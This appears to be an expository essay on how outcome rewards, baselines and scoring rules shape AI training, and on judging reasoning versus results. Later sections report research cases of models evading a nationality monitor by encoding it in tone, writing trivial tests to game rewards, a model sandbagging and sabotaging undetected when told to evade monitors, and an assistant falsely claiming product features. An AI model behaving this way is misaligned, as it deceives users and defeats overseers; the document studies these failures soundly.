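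### How a result changes the system

A system's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is usually a prompt and the action is a response. The system samples $N$ actions from its policy, and the training procedure then estimates how to improve the policy:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_i - b(s_i)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

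This is the policy gradient with a baseline. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) gives a version that treats each token in the response as a separate action.

- $s_i$ is the situation, and $a_i$ is the action the system sampled in it.
- $\theta$ stands for the system's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the system gave to that action.
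- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the change in the parameters that would most quickly make that action more likely.
- $r_i$ is the reward for the result.
- $b(s_i)$ is the baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward in that situation. It must not depend on the action.
- $\hat g$ is the direction in which the procedure moves the parameters, by a small step.

An action that earns more than the baseline becomes more likely, and an action that earns less becomes less likely.

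Suppose a system can take a sound action, which succeeds 60% of the time, or a reckless one, which succeeds 50% of the time. It starts by picking them equally often. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the baseline is zero, so only successes lead to updates. In 100 tries, the system will on average take each action 50 times, and 30 updates will favour the sound action while 25 favour the reckless one.

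Each of these updates is a case of resulting. A reckless action that happened to work becomes more likely, just as Duke's drunk driver may drive drunk again after getting home safely. The 20 sound actions that failed receive no reward. A single lucky success changes the system's behaviour as if it had proved the reckless action right, even though the procedure involves no false belief about that action.

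The average update is not a case of resulting, because luck helps both actions and only the difference in their success rates remains. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the sound action, and suppose the system has one parameter, the logarithm of the odds of choosing that action. The average update is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\times 0.6 - (1-\pi)\pi \times 0.5 = 0.1\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

This is positive as long as the system sometimes takes each action. It is 0.025 when the two actions are equally likely and 0.009 when the system takes the sound action 90% of the time, so learning slows but doesn't change direction. In general, the average of $\hat g$ points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

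### What the baseline does

With a baseline of 0.55, the average reward in the example, a success counts as +0.45 and a failure as −0.55. The average update is still 0.025, because subtracting the same number from every reward pushes equally for and against each action. But the updates vary less, so about 16% of batches of 100 tries would favour the reckless action overall, compared with about 23% without the baseline.

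A better baseline can also remove some of the luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a player, Alice, who makes mistakes but wins because her teammate Megan plays well. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so without a baseline the win makes all of Alice's moves more likely, including her mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill would be close to 1, so the win would teach Alice almost nothing.

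This adjustment is fair only because Megan's skill didn't depend on how Alice played. A baseline shouldn't remove luck that the system's own action made more likely, such as a hurricane ruining outdoor work that the system scheduled in hurricane season.

### When averaging fails

The smaller the difference between two actions, the more tries averaging needs to detect it. Long tasks make this harder, because a single reward at the end is the only feedback on every step. Suppose a task consists of ten yes-or-no choices and gives a reward only if all ten are right. A system that guesses will get one about once in 1,024 attempts. If a program scored each choice separately, one attempt would reveal all ten answers. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between the two kinds of feedback can be exponential.

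*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests a related problem with a task of 100 steps. The first action leads to either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the final action earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. The luck branch has a 50% chance of giving about the same reward almost immediately. A system that plays the skill branch correctly earns about twice as much on average, but systems trained with methods that can't link the final reward to the first action end up choosing the luck branch.

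Rare harms can also distort training, even over many tries. Suppose a shortcut succeeds 65% of the time but destroys valuable data once in 10,000 tries, which the developer scores as −1,000. Its average reward is about 0.55, which is worse than the sound action's 0.60. But there is a 90% chance that the harm never happens in 1,000 tries, in which case training will favour the shortcut. If the harm does happen, that one update will be about a thousand times larger than the update for a success, and may change the system far more than it should. These errors average out over all possible training runs, but a developer usually does only one run.

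When the reward differs from what the developer wants, more data only makes the system better at earning the wrong reward. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and to estimate how likely its answer was to be right. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's estimates became so poor that it would have scored better by always reporting zero confidence.

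Chandak and colleagues also tried a reward based on the stated probability $q$, which pays $1-(1-q)^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. The model then answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. On a hard question, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 more on average than "Unknown", so the reward barely favored guessing. They therefore added a reward of 1 for a correct answer, which raises the average gain from such a guess to 0.11. The added reward doesn't depend on $q$, so the model still earns the most on average by stating its actual confidence. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

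A score that is wrong at random does less damage. Suppose a faulty program passes 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes. The sound action then earns a reward 52% of the time and the reckless one 45%, so the sound action is still rewarded more often, though by a smaller margin. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) used these error rates when training models on mathematics problems. One of its two corrections subtracts 0.1 from each observed reward and divides the result by 0.7, which restores the right average. Models trained with either correction did nearly as well as models trained on accurate rewards.

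*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested five methods, including one of these corrections, on problems with wrong reference answers. None did significantly better than ordinary training on the same data, and all fell well short of training on correct answers. The kind of error may explain the difference, because random errors vary from one response to the next and tend to cancel out, while a wrong reference answer skews the grading of every response to a problem in the same way.

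### Why events can teach a system to forecast

Outcome rewards seem poorly suited to forecasting, because whether an event happens doesn't show how probable it was. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, uses the example of whether a fair die will land on six. The right forecast is one in six, but if the die lands on six, a forecast of 100% gets a higher reward.

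A proper scoring rule is one on which the true probability earns the best expected score. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

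$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, which measures the luck in the event. The other term is smallest when $p = q$.

For the die, a forecast of one in six has an expected Brier score of 0.139, compared with 0.167 for a forecast of 0% and 0.833 for a forecast of 100%. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Some reasonable-looking scores are not. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the result, the expected penalty would be 0.278 for a forecast of one in six and only 0.167 for a forecast of 0%, so a system would learn to forecast 0%.

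The best forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a system's expected loss, beyond what luck makes unavoidable, into two gaps. The information gap comes from failing to find available evidence, and the reporting gap comes from stating the wrong probability for the evidence the system found.

Suppose the articles a system has read support a probability of 60%. Reading the rest would have raised this to 80% or lowered it to 40%, with equal chances, but the system reports 90%. Its average squared distance from the better-informed probability is

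$$\frac{(0.9-0.8)^2 + (0.9-0.4)^2}{2} = 0.13 = 0.2^2 + 0.3^2$$

The information gap is 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.09. The surgeon who skipped a routine scan had an information gap, although her recommendation was sound given the figure she had. An outcome reward penalises both gaps, and a bad score doesn't show which one caused it.

### Sixteen forecasts of one event

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Levy usually sampled 16 forecasts for each question. Luck in how the event turned out affects the rewards of all 16, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

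Let $p_i$ be one of the forecasts, $y$ the result, and the reward the negative Brier score. After subtracting the group's average, the reward is

$$r_i - \bar r = 2y\,(p_i - \bar p) - \big(p_i^2 - \overline{p^2}\big)$$

where a bar means an average over the 16 forecasts. The same $y$ appears in every reward. Sampling more forecasts gives a better picture of what the system tends to say, but no more information about the world.

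Suppose the event has a 60% chance of happening, and that eight of the forecasts say 60% and eight say 90%. If the event happens, the better forecasts end up 0.075 below the average and the overconfident ones 0.075 above it. If it doesn't happen, the better forecasts end up 0.225 above the average and the overconfident ones 0.225 below. On average, the better forecasts gain:

$$0.6 \times (-0.075) + 0.4 \times 0.225 = 0.045$$

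But 60% of the time, all eight overconfident forecasts win together. If the developer instead scores both forecasts on 16 independent events of this kind, the overconfident one has only about a 7% chance of winning overall, because at least 13 of the events would have to happen.

Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether events of this kind happen 80% or 50% of the time. If one such event happens, by Bayes' rule she should multiply the odds of the 80% rate by 1.6, however many forecasts the system made about it. If she counted the 16 forecasts as 16 events, she would multiply the odds by about 1,800.

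*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) says that comparing forecasts made from the same information reduces the variance from noisy outcomes. This is true of the part of the score that all the forecasts share. When a surprising event gives most of them a bad score, subtracting the average removes that shared penalty, but it doesn't remove the luck that decides whether high forecasts score better than low ones.

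The same luck can also affect many questions, since one election may settle them all. Ye and colleagues asked their system to forecast each event on several dates, which produced 3,965 forecasting tasks from only 1,028 events. In testing, they allowed for this by calculating margins of error from whole events instead of separate forecasts. Training on several dates per event still gave a better score, 0.626 compared with 0.668 for training on one date (lower is better). The events were the same in both cases, so the system saw no additional outcomes, but it presumably learned more about how to use evidence at different times before an event.

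### Training on resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. The model went through the questions in chronological order and saw each only once, because a second pass would have let it memorise the results. A second round of experiments added about 100,000 questions generated by a program.

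The models were tested on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
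| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another policy-gradient method with a baseline. The best trained model closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. Its lead over o1, a much larger model, was small but statistically significant, although the trained model combined seven answers. The model trained with modified GRPO also led o1, but not significantly. Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose method generated the extra questions, so independent replications would be useful.

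The market was more accurate than the model, but the model's forecasts apparently contained some information that the prices didn't reflect. In a simulation, one-share bets on every question cost $433 and made a profit of $52, nearly all of it on questions where the market probability was between 40% and 60%.

### How a small change in the formula produces overconfidence

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of the forecasts from a model trained this way were below 10% or above 90%, including many at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, though some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

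The example of the 16 forecasts shows why. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.075 if the event happens and 0.225 if it doesn't, so after division every reward is +1 or −1. The average for the better forecasts is now

$$0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 1 = -0.2$$

and training favours the forecast of 90%. The Brier score is still proper, but the division makes the occasional large penalty for overconfidence count no more than the frequent small gain.

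Bereket and Leskovec tested this with 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen probability of a "yes". A very simple model trained with standard GRPO learned to predict 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then used results from real experiments to train a language model to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration errors were 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

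In both tests, accuracy was nearly the same with and without the division, because accuracy depended only on whether a forecast was above or below 50%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model with both the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

### Learning from results or from probabilities

If luck makes results a noisy training signal, training a system directly on probabilities might work better. Levy tested this with school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a percentage. One model trained on the actual answers. Another trained on random results, so that a problem whose answer was 30 had a 30% chance of counting as 100 and otherwise counted as 0. A third received rewards only for putting its answers in the right format.

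After 512 problems, the model that trained on the true answers was right about 75% of the time. The models that trained on random results averaged about 65%, and the one rewarded only for format about 67.5%. Levy concludes that the random results were usually harmful. However, the gap of about 2.5 points between those models and the format-only model is only about one standard deviation across repeated runs, so the models may have learned nothing from the random results.

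Levy also used the standard form of GRPO and later wrote that this weakens the results of his outcome-based experiments. His small test therefore shows that learning from probabilities can be much faster, but not that a system can't learn from outcomes. Turtel and colleagues used about 20 times as many questions as Levy even in their smaller experiment, and their models improved.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so Levy used the prices of 512 Polymarket questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then matched the market's probabilities more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic. But a system that learns only to copy prices can't learn where the market is wrong. It can learn this from how events turn out, although outcomes are noisier than prices.

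### Later experiments

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 resolved events, using the logarithmic score and four forecasts per event. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A related model seven times as large had a Brier score of 0.211. The comparison didn't include Metaculus's own forecasters.

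More recent systems also learn to search for evidence. Ye and colleagues trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to do this and tested it on 230 events from March to May 2026. Its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score, summed over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624.

To find out what the system had learned, they collected the articles that the original and trained models had found, and had four models forecast from each set without searching: the original model, the trained one, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four forecast better from the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better judgment of the evidence rather than better searching.

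*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions finished ahead of four leading models. Its Brier score on 265 test questions was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is tiny, and both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The market scored 0.189. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, which is better evidence that it learned something from the results.

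All of these experiments used past events, so the researchers had to keep the results out of what the models read, which is difficult. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from news articles and found that more than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer. When they trained a model on questions without removing these leaks, it got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer instead of weighing evidence.

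*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by using events that haven't happened yet. Its program writes about 2,000 new questions a day, stores the system's forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and calculates the rewards once the results are known. The system can't have read the answers, but every reward is delayed.

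## Judging an AI system's reasoning as well as its results

Even when the result of a forecast won't be known for months, an AI system has usually written down its reasons by the time it makes the forecast. Many language models now produce a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer or act. An overseer, a person or program that checks the system's work, can use this passage to judge the decision immediately, as a reviewer might judge a surgeon's recommendation from the patient's file.

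The screening-off proof shows that an overseer who could see all of a system's reasons and assess them correctly would learn nothing more about the decision from its result. The result adds more when she can see or follow less of the reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, warn that a model's written steps don't necessarily represent its internal reasoning, most of which may never appear in words. Even complete reasoning may be too hard to follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and recognised as brilliant only after the game. An overseer who judged AlphaGo's moves by the reasons she could follow would have rated that move poorly, and the program's record of wins was a better guide.

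### Combining reasoning and results

Let $R$ stand for how the reasoning looks to the overseer, and let $S$, $\bar S$ and $O$ stand for a sound decision, an unsound one and the outcome, as before. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid R, O)}{P(\bar S \mid R, O)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\bar S)} \times \frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(R \mid \bar S)} \times \frac{P(O \mid R, S)}{P(O \mid R, \bar S)}$$

The overseer multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the reasoning, then by the likelihood ratio of the outcome among decisions with similar reasoning.

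Suppose she reviews 200 decisions, 100 sound and 100 unsound. The reasoning looks careful to her in 90 of the sound decisions and 50 of the unsound ones. Sound decisions succeed 80% of the time, whether their reasoning looks careful or careless. Unsound ones succeed 60% of the time if their reasoning looks careful and 40% if it looks careless, which averages to 50%, as in the running example.

| Reasoning | Result | Ratio for the reasoning | Ratio for the result | Probability that the decision was sound |
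|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Success | 1.8 | 1.33 | 71% |
| Careful | Failure | 1.8 | 0.50 | 47% |
| Careless | Success | 0.2 | 2.00 | 29% |
| Careless | Failure | 0.2 | 0.33 | 6% |

With these numbers, she should think better of a careful-looking decision that failed than of a careless-looking one that succeeded. A failure has a ratio of 0.4 when she knows nothing about the reasoning, but 0.5 when the reasoning looks careful, because unsound decisions that look careful fail less often than other unsound decisions. The ratio of 1.8 for careful-looking reasoning already reflects part of the difference between sound and unsound decisions. If she combined it with 0.4, she would count that part twice and end at 42%.

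An overseer who can't read the reasoning can judge only by the result, and a failure lowers her probability that the decision was sound from 50% to 29%. If she could read the reasoning, and it looked careful in every sound decision and in no unsound one, she would know whether the decision was sound before seeing the result, and a failure wouldn't change her probability.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

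Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of process supervision and outcome rewards for a language model. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 23.5% of the time for the first and 22.3% for the second.

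Human raters then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each version. They found a mistake in 19.8% of the solutions from the version trained on answers, and in 11.4% of those from the version trained on solutions. The raters often disagreed, so these figures are rough. Counting only mistakes that both raters agreed on gives 7.9% and 4.8%. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, which gave the right answer, 12. An outcome reward would have reinforced the false step along with the others.

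A program can nevertheless learn to judge reasoning from results. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores solutions, using only labels that said whether the final answer was right. Its scores for individual steps matched human judgments of those steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. Training the problem-solving model on these scores instead of on correct answers reduced its rate of reasoning mistakes from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that mathematics may be unusually favourable, because wrong steps in it seldom lead to right answers. In other tasks, a system can get a good result by behaving badly, for example by manipulating users into reporting more satisfaction.

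About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) reported a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. People working for OpenAI labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model was trained to predict these labels. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be right, would score about 60%. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts at each problem gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

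The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Their best process-trained model replaced the human labellers. Step labels worked best. Labels for whole solutions worked better when that model assigned them than when a program checked only the final answer, because the program accepted solutions that reached the right answer by luck. The experiments did not use reinforcement learning, so they are evidence that step labels produce a better reward model, but not that a system trained with that reward model will reason better.

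The human labellers also knew whether a solution's result was right, because they saw the correct final answer. This can help someone who has misunderstood a problem. Hedden's argument about doubt applies here, because a labeller who is unsure whether a step is valid can learn something from whether it led to the correct answer. The researchers also used results to decide which reasoning to examine. Most of the solutions they sent to labellers had wrong answers but high scores from the current reward model, so each of these was sure to contain a mistake that the model had missed. They estimate that this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. About three quarters of the steps in these solutions were correct, so the labellers still saw plenty of good reasoning.

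### How much data a system needs to learn from results

Labelling steps is expensive, but Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, developers can get the same benefit from results alone by collecting more of them. In their model, every step has a true score, which process supervision reveals, while outcome supervision reveals only the total. A developer who has only totals can look for the step scores that fit them best, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from the total prices of enough different baskets.

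With high probability, the error in estimating how well a policy would do is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of possible scoring rules and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ is large if the policy often does things that are rare in the recorded attempts. The error grows as a fixed power of $H$, not exponentially, and quadrupling the number of attempts would halve it.

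The earlier task of ten yes-or-no choices is different because it gives a reward only when all ten are right, rather than adding up a score for each choice. A system that guesses therefore earns the reward about once in 1,024 attempts. If the system learned how many of its choices were right, it could find all ten answers in at most 11 attempts by changing one choice at a time.

The theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of the steps' true scores. That assumption fails for the solution about face masks, which contains a false step and still earns full marks. Collecting more final answers wouldn't correct this. Jia and colleagues have a good argument that process supervision saves less data than developers had thought, but developers may also want it because it rewards correct steps.

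Jia and colleagues also prove that a developer can derive good step scores from results by measuring how much a step raises the expected final reward above what some policy would usually get from that point. This can save the cost of human labels, but a step that raises the expected reward by deceiving the final grader will also get a high score.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

A developer who rewards good reasoning can only reward what the overseer takes to be good reasoning. A system can earn that reward by reasoning better or by writing more persuasively, and training will reinforce whichever works. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that systems can exploit rewards for reasoning steps more easily than rewards for results if the developer specifies the step rewards badly.

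In the example of the 200 decisions, suppose that training on the overseer's reward makes the reasoning look careful in 90 of the unsound decisions instead of 50, without changing any of the choices. Careful-looking reasoning is now equally common in sound and unsound decisions, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is useless as evidence of soundness. If a decision with careful-looking reasoning fails, the overseer should put the probability that it was sound at 29%, but she will put it at 47% if she keeps using the old ratios.

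Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a test in which a system's text could look acceptable while carrying information it was supposed to leave out. A language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality.

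The model had learned to hint at nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher, whose loan should be approved according to the data, the rewritten application included praise for a low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", which made refusal the correct decision, the new version included a warning that the same income and expenses left little to spare. The model performed much worse when the nationalities were changed but the correct decisions were kept the same, which confirmed that it was using nationality.

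The monitor probably didn't cause this. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model gained by mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that an outcome reward can lead a model to use information that its text appears to omit, but not that penalising the text taught the model to hide it.

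Developers have also rewarded chains of thought by mistake. When OpenAI trained some recent models, its graders (language models that help set the rewards) could see the models' chains of thought. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, this affected 1.5% of the runs that trained GPT-5.4 Thinking. A similar mistake at Anthropic affected 8% of the training episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found its mistake after building a program to detect this kind of access. It concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had much effect, because the graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and a general measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed about the same.

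Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, but pointed out that this evidence could miss a small and important change. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected runs, and the grader penalizes it each time. That would be 15 of every million runs overall. (The reviewer gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) Enough reinforcement learning might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without giving it up, and the general measure would hardly change. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at about 3%. Rewarding only a model's final answers can also change its written reasoning, so keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought may not be enough.

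The chain of thought has become less reliable as evidence in at least one recent model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict things of interest about a system's behaviour. It found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't appear to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the models' lack of control as reassuring. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the previous model did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

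OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. However, *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement in Astra's system card (its technical safety report) that the standard evaluations also show decreases. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026) quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

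Suppose that 10% of a system's runs involve misconduct and that the chain of thought reveals it in 80% of those runs. If a run's chain of thought contains nothing suspicious, the probability that the run involved misconduct falls from 10% to about 2%. If the detection rate drops from 80% to 40%, that probability falls only to about 6%.

The overview gives no cause for the decrease, so it isn't evidence that anyone had rewarded Astra for good-looking reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's looped Transformers, a design that can let a model do more of its reasoning without words. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They weren't necessarily worried about Astra itself.

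### Ratings after simulated consequences

An overseer who can't trust persuasive reasoning can wait to see what it leads to. In the usual reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's answers as soon as they read them, so a rating depends partly on what the answer led them to expect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating an answer's consequences before anyone rates it.

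They tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see which models have it. Buying a product without the required feature is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Buying one with the feature is worth 1 if it was the cheapest suitable product and less if the customer overpaid. In one case, an assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while one trained on ratings given after the simulated purchase correctly said that none did.

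A language model supplied the ratings for training and also simulated the customers' decisions and what followed. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
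| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with the two assistants at first, so their first impressions gave them almost no way to tell which one had served them better. They could tell once they learned whether the product met their needs.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because training doesn't reward the assistant for encouraging mistakes that don't depend on what it says. But such mistakes can still do harm. If cheap televisions always broke in the simulation but not in reality, the assistant would learn to recommend expensive ones.

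Chance also played little part in these tests, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. The method could fail where good advice often turns out badly, because the training data compared two conversations at a time. Suppose one adviser recommends the earlier gamble with a 90% chance of $100, another recommends the one with a 20% chance of $1,000, and a rater compares one simulated result from each. The safe advice will look better 72% of the time, the risky advice will look better 20% of the time, and they will tie otherwise. Training on these preferences would favour the safe advice, although the risky advice is worth more on average. Raters could avoid this by seeing many simulated results for each piece of advice, or by scoring results according to their size.

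### Approval that ignores later results

Farquhar and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), has an overseer judge in advance how useful each action will be, and never rewards an action for what happens later. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected later rewards:

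$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

$T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of more distant rewards. MONA replaces the whole sum with an approval reward $r^A$ and maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward. The system can still make long-term plans, but only because the overseer approves of steps that she expects to be useful later.

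MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system uses one step to set up an undeserved reward in a later one. In one test, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little, and another for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Its rewards were high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, each step had the same reward, but the reward for passing the tests no longer reinforced how the model had written them. The model earned less reward than with ordinary reinforcement learning but wrote better programs.

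Scoring every step is therefore not enough. Both models were rewarded for each step, but only the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gained from making its later results easier to achieve. Once it did, passing a test was very little evidence that its program was good. In the loan test, MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicants' nationalities did not change its decisions.

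The approval has to be based on a forecast rather than on observed results. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the overseer's approval with a measure of how accurately a separate, fixed model made decisions from the rewritten applications. The system being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it soon learned to influence the fixed model through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines approval that depends partly on results. As that dependence increases, the protection may weaken, until the method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

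MONA can't stop a system from cheating in a single step. For example, a model could write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. A system also gains by making an action look better to the overseer than it is, the problem that Liang and colleagues set out to solve. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that developers can detect single-step cheating more easily and that other methods of oversight should deal with it.

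Each method guards against a different kind of deception. Simulated consequences help when a system could mislead the person rating it but couldn't affect whether its claims were true, as with the television. An overseer's forecast is safer when the system could tamper with the results. The loan test suggests that simulation doesn't always prevent tampering, because a simulated customer who acts on the system's words is a little like the fixed model the system learned to steer.

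Like Babichenko's tests, MONA gives up some good results to make cheating harder. A system trained with it would probably never have learned AlphaGo's surprising move, because no overseer would have approved of the move beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. A developer could still use results to check the overseer's forecasts, since the danger comes from rewarding the system for results, not from looking at them. But if she kept adjusting the overseer to approve whatever had worked, its approval would gradually come to depend on results.

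### Testing decisions for coherence

An overseer can also look for signs of bad decisions in the pattern of a system's choices, without reading its reasoning or waiting for results. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, distinguishes between checking choices against an answer key and checking whether they fit together. He rejects answer keys based on outcomes because outcomes depend on uncertain events the decision maker can't control, and because these keys don't account for what the decision maker knew and wanted. He would accept one only under strong assumptions, such as the decision maker having the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. A key based on expert judgment avoids the problem of luck, but it is expensive and depends on which experts one asks.

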